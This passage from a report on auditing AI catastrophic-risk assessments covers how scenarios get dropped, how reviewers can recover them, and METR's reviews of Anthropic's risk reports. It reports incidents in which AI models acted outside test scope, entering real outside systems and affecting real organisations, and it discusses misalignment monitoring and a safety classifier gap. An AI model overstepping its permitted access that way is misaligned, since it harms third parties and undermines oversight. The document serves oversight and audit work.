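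The objection has little force against scenario A, because even the scenario's sceptics gave it a probability of 0.01%, far above the range where these paradoxes arise. It still holds against ranking by expected loss alone. It is much weaker against the two-supporter rule and the watch list, because neither multiplies probability by harm, and a mugger who got past both would take up only four hours of staff time.

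### Manipulation by advocates

Under a two-supporter rule, two determined allies can keep any scenario in the assessment. They may be sincere, or they may want to get funding for their own research or harm a rival's product. Ranking by the mean gives them even more influence, because one member of a 20-person panel who answers 50% can move a scenario with a million possible deaths far above A.

The best protection is to limit what an advocate can obtain for a scenario. Two supporters should be enough to put it on the watch list, but a 100-hour analysis should also require answers to the panel's questions about how the scenario leads to harm. Organisers can ask for supporters from different employers and have each write out the steps separately. If the two accounts differ on how the harm happens, they may describe two scenarios with one supporter each.

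Some manipulation would still get through, but most companies are probably biased toward a shorter list of scenarios. A developer that wants to release a model gains more from a short list than any outside expert gains from a long one.

### Watch lists that nobody reads

A team can follow every rule, write an excellent entry for scenario A and never look at it again, much as NASA neglected its open action on the October 2002 foam strike. An unused watch list may even do harm, because managers can cite it as proof that they considered a danger. Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to set up structures and processes that make risk assessment results affect decisions.

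One such process changes what happens when nobody acts. If an owner misses a review date, the scenario could automatically go back to the screening panel, or the company could be unable to approve its next model release until someone has reviewed the entry. Ignoring the list would then cause a delay that managers would notice. Owners could get around this by writing "no change" on every entry the night before a release. Requiring them to record one new piece of evidence, or a search that found none, would make that harder, though an owner in a hurry could still do a poor job.

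The objection that busy managers will ignore old entries has the weakest reply, because no wording of a rule can make them take those entries seriously. Assessors have better replies to the other objections. They can keep records short to manage a flood of scenarios, and they can stop very improbable claims of enormous harm (Pascal's mugging) from drawing on the main budget.

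## Checking a finished assessment for missing scenarios

To find out which scenarios a team left out, a reviewer needs documents besides the finished assessment, starting with the longest list of scenarios the team ever had. This might be a photograph of a workshop whiteboard, a panel's questionnaire or an early version of the risk register. The reviewer should ask for the original file, because a list tidied up for the review may already lack the missing scenarios. If nobody kept an early list, the reviewer should report that.

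### Accounting for every scenario

The reviewer then compares the early list with the final one and works out what happened to each scenario. Here is an invented example that starts with 60:

| What happened | Scenarios | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Studied in full | 8 | Whether the analysis still includes the worst version |
| Merged with another scenario | 14 | Whether the combined entry keeps each pathway and the largest death toll |
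| Put on the watch list | 20 | Whether the owner did the last review |
| Dropped with a written reason | 11 | Whether the reason still holds |
| Missing without explanation | 7 | Who removed it, and why |

The rows have to add up to 60. The reviewer should count scenarios added later separately, because the total could still be 60 if seven original scenarios were missing and seven new ones had been added.

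Merged scenarios need particular care because the team may have analysed only a milder case. If it merged scenario A into an entry called "biological misuse" and then analysed an outbreak with 200 deaths, A would count as merged even though nobody had analysed a scenario with a million deaths.

To trace the seven missing scenarios, the reviewer can check meeting minutes and the edit history of the team's spreadsheet, then ask the people involved. Sometimes nobody chose to remove a scenario, because a filter hid every row below a likelihood cut-off. The reviewer should then treat the person who set the cut-off as having made the decision, and ask whether that person knew what it would remove. If time is short, the reviewer should start with the scenarios that could do the most harm.

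### Testing old reasons on the present model

A reason for dropping a scenario applies to a particular model and use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, based its template for AI developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. Under the template, a developer repeats its full assessment after a material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what it can access, or the assumptions behind the earlier decision. For each dropped scenario, a reviewer can ask whether any of these changes has occurred since the scenario was dropped.

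The template also has two exclusions specific enough to test. METR leaves radiological weapons out of one risk tier because it expects them to kill relatively few people. That tier starts at more than 100 deaths, so a developer that set the threshold at 50 would have to reconsider the exclusion. METR leaves out nuclear weapons because nuclear material is extremely hard to get and AI models could not overcome that obstacle. A developer would have to reconsider this exclusion if a new model could help someone steal the material, but not if the model just knew more physics.

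If a team dropped a scenario because a safeguard would block it, the reviewer should ask for evidence that the safeguard was working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a technology blog, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter). Any decision that relied on that filter could have been wrong for most of a year, even though the paperwork looked correct.

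### A record of dropping scenario A

Suppose the twenty-member panel had dropped scenario A. An adequate record might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Up to 1,000,000 deaths |
| Pathway | The model coaches a novice through laboratory work, a supplier that has stopped checking customers fills the order, and the novice releases a pathogen |
| Estimates over five years | 5% from three experts, 0.01% from seventeen; mean 0.76% |
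| Rule | 70% vote; three of twenty in favour |
| Reason | Novices who used the model in a trial failed at the laboratory work |
| Applies to | Model 1, text only, public version |
| Objection | The trial lasted two days, but an attacker could take months |
| Decided by | The panel's chair, by name, on 12 March 2026 |
| Evidence | The trial report and the panel's comments, with their locations |
| Reopen if | A model can interpret photographs of experiments, or a longer trial succeeds |

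The record lists the rule and the reason on separate lines because a reviewer who saw only the vote would know how A was removed but couldn't test the reason for considering its removal safe.

The "applies to" line becomes more useful over time. If Model 2 can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest a correction, the trial of Model 1 no longer settles the question, and a reviewer doesn't need to be a biologist to see this. The objection also identifies a weakness that the trial had from the start.

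Someone should write the record when the panel makes the decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI developers' safety cases with those in older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Engineers in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power maintain one from the start of development until they retire the system, and base it on a formal record of hazards. Feakins and colleagues find that work on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model. They warn against "paper safety", in which people use a safety case to rubber-stamp a decision. If the file on A dates from the week before the review, the reviewer should treat it as a reconstruction.

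### Estimating what two teams both missed

These checks can't find a scenario that was never on the early list. To estimate how many such scenarios there are, a reviewer can have two teams list scenarios independently and count how many appear on both lists. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

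Suppose one team lists 30 scenarios, the other lists 25, and 15 appear on both lists. The second team found 15 of the first team's 30, or half. If it also found half of all the scenarios there are, its 25 are half the total:

estimated total = 30 × 25 / 15 = 50

Together the teams found 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 different scenarios, so about 10 are on neither list.

The formula assumes that every scenario is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will list the famous ones and miss most of the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. The same two lists could come from a field with 100 scenarios:

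| | Number that exist | First team finds | Second team finds | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20 | 18 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Obscure | 80 | 12 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 25 | 15 |

Here the teams have missed 60 scenarios, not 10, and nearly all are obscure. The reviewer could estimate the size of the obscure group separately, but that estimate would drop from 120 to 60 if the teams had two obscure scenarios in common instead of one.

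Teams with similar training cause a related error. If both teams read the same papers and use the same chatbot for ideas, their lists will overlap more. With 20 shared scenarios instead of 15, the estimated total falls to 37.5. The teams would seem to have missed only two or three scenarios, even though together they found 35 instead of 40.

The estimate can also be too high, because teams with very different expertise, such as hackers and virologists, would have few scenarios in common. The reviewer also has to decide when two descriptions refer to the same scenario. A strict reviewer who found only 10 matches would estimate a total of 75. Even if all the assumptions held, chance could easily produce 13 or 17 matches instead of 15, which would give totals of about 58 and 44.

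When the teams have similar backgrounds, the reviewer should treat the result as a rough minimum. The result also doesn't show how harmful the missing scenarios are. Adding a third team from a different field would help more than improving the formula, because that team might find some of the missing scenarios.

### Comparing the list with later incidents

A reviewer can also test an old scenario list against incidents that have happened since. For each incident, the reviewer checks whether the team studied the pathway, listed it but dropped it, or never thought of it. If the team dropped it, the reviewer should reread the reason. If the team never listed it, its method for finding scenarios needs attention.

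Several incidents involving Anthropic's models can be used for this test. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents on 30 July, in which its models got into outside companies' systems during tests.

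The reviewer has to use a list written before the incidents. Anthropic published its second risk report, for February to July 2026, in mid-August, when its staff already knew about all of these incidents. The first report, from February, would be a fairer test of what Anthropic had foreseen.

The list of incidents may be incomplete too. Anthropic found the three July cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that staff found a fourth incident, from January, only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first stage flagged, and the search found no further incidents as serious.

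This check mostly tests how well a team foresees fairly common failures, since the catastrophes in tail scenarios haven't happened. The reviewer can learn a little more by checking whether these incidents, though not catastrophes themselves, included steps in catastrophic pathways. For example, a model that acts outside a test has completed one step of several such pathways.

### Planting known scenarios

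A reviewer can also test the screen by adding scenarios to the early list and seeing which ones survive. Some should be serious tail scenarios with sound pathways, perhaps adapted from real accidents in other industries. Others should be worthless, because otherwise a screen that keeps everything would pass. Murray and colleagues did something similar when they inserted three false probabilities into an expert's review.

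If the screen keeps all ten serious scenarios, the formula for zero failures gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the share of such scenarios it drops. With thirty planted scenarios, the bound would be about 10%. If the screen drops four of the ten, that is clear evidence of a problem, and the reviewer can trace which rule removed them.

Anthropic's large search could be checked the same way, because staff already knew of four incidents it should find. It found all four, but with so few cases, the upper bound on the share of incidents it could miss is 53%. All four came from one outside partner's tests and involved the same setup mistake, so they provide little evidence about how well the search would find other kinds of incidents.

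The planted scenarios have to look like the others in length, style and detail, or the panel will spot them. Someone outside the panel should keep a list of them and reveal it as soon as screening ends, so that analysts don't spend 100 hours studying an invented scenario.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside reviewer's findings depend on access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that "threat modeling is sufficient". Someone looking for missing scenarios should start with the claim about threat modeling, because it says, in effect, that Anthropic's list of pathways is good enough. That claim gets about two of the report's 186 pages, compared with about twelve for the claim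 that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

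Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples in the internal version, unavailable to outsiders, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the public report would conclude.

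If the risk is low mainly because the model's capability is limited, assessors have to test that conclusion again with each stronger model. This can matter soon. In its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

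The October reviewers could question Anthropic's reasoning and propose pathways of their own. But they had only the finished report, so they could not compare it with an early list of scenarios or find out who had removed one.

METR had much more access for the November review, including extensive non-public data, but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

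*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and it has close social ties to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. These ties are a good reason to give less weight to METR's agreement that the risk is low, but a weaker reason to doubt its criticisms, since reviewers are more likely to soften criticism of friends than to invent it.

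METR's reviews have also led to corrections. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR later said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Reviewers also leave out scenarios. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined whether agents could start operating without their developer's permission. According to *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an online summary, METR explicitly excluded indirect ways AI could undermine human control. Because METR disclosed the exclusion, another reviewer can examine them.

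### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to covering dropped scenarios. For each model, companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report describing how they identified systemic risks, the results of their risk modelling, and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must also record the key decisions in their assessments and show these records to the AI Office on request. A decision to drop a scenario could count as a key decision, but the Code does not explicitly require a list of dropped scenarios.

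Under METR's template, the developer publishes the specific risks it considered and its reasons for including or excluding each one. This would improve on most published frameworks. But a company could remove scenario A from the biological weapons category and still truthfully report that it had included biological weapons.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the developer's model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. To use the first exception under METR's template, the developer must find no materially different risk scenarios for the new model. A reviewer should check how thoroughly the developer looked for them, because a team that reuses an incomplete list of scenarios will find nothing new.

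California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but they must describe what they redacted and why, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law doesn't require an outside audit or a list of the scenarios a developer dropped before its assessment.

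Federal commitments are voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. If the companies keep early lists and records of dropped scenarios and show them to these auditors, the auditors can compare them with the final assessment.

Anthropic has also begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. With that access, the team could in principle ask for early drafts and talk to the people who removed scenarios, which the October reviewers could not do.

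### The costs of disclosure

A complete file of dropped scenarios would be dangerous to publish because it would describe, step by step, ways to cause mass harm that the company had decided not to study and might have no safeguards against. Anthropic gives this kind of reason for keeping some safety information private, and adds that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. It told METR that its November redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and a reader who can't see the redacted text can't tell which mattered more.

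Written records create legal risk too. Courts used TEPCO's internal records to reconstruct what its managers knew about the tsunami risk, and a company lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to write things down. Rules that require a record would help, because a missing record would itself be a violation.

Checking for missing scenarios takes relatively little staff time. If checking each of the 18 dropped or missing scenarios in the earlier example took three hours, the total would be 54 hours, about 5% of the 1,000-hour budget in the previous section.

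The company can avoid most of the security problem by giving different readers different versions. A reviewer with secure access can read the pathways, while the public gets the number of scenarios at each stage, the rules used to remove scenarios, and general reasons. The company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its early list, which is a short code calculated from the file. A later reviewer could use the code to confirm that nobody had changed the list, and the code would reveal nothing about the contents. A reviewer who has read the full text can also judge whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR (2026) did in a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

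Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then reach their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluators did good work. She accepts that evaluators will never publish everything, and notes that METR did not publish the prompts or code from that investigation. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that without such evidence, an outside reader has to presume that the company has not silently left out the worst.
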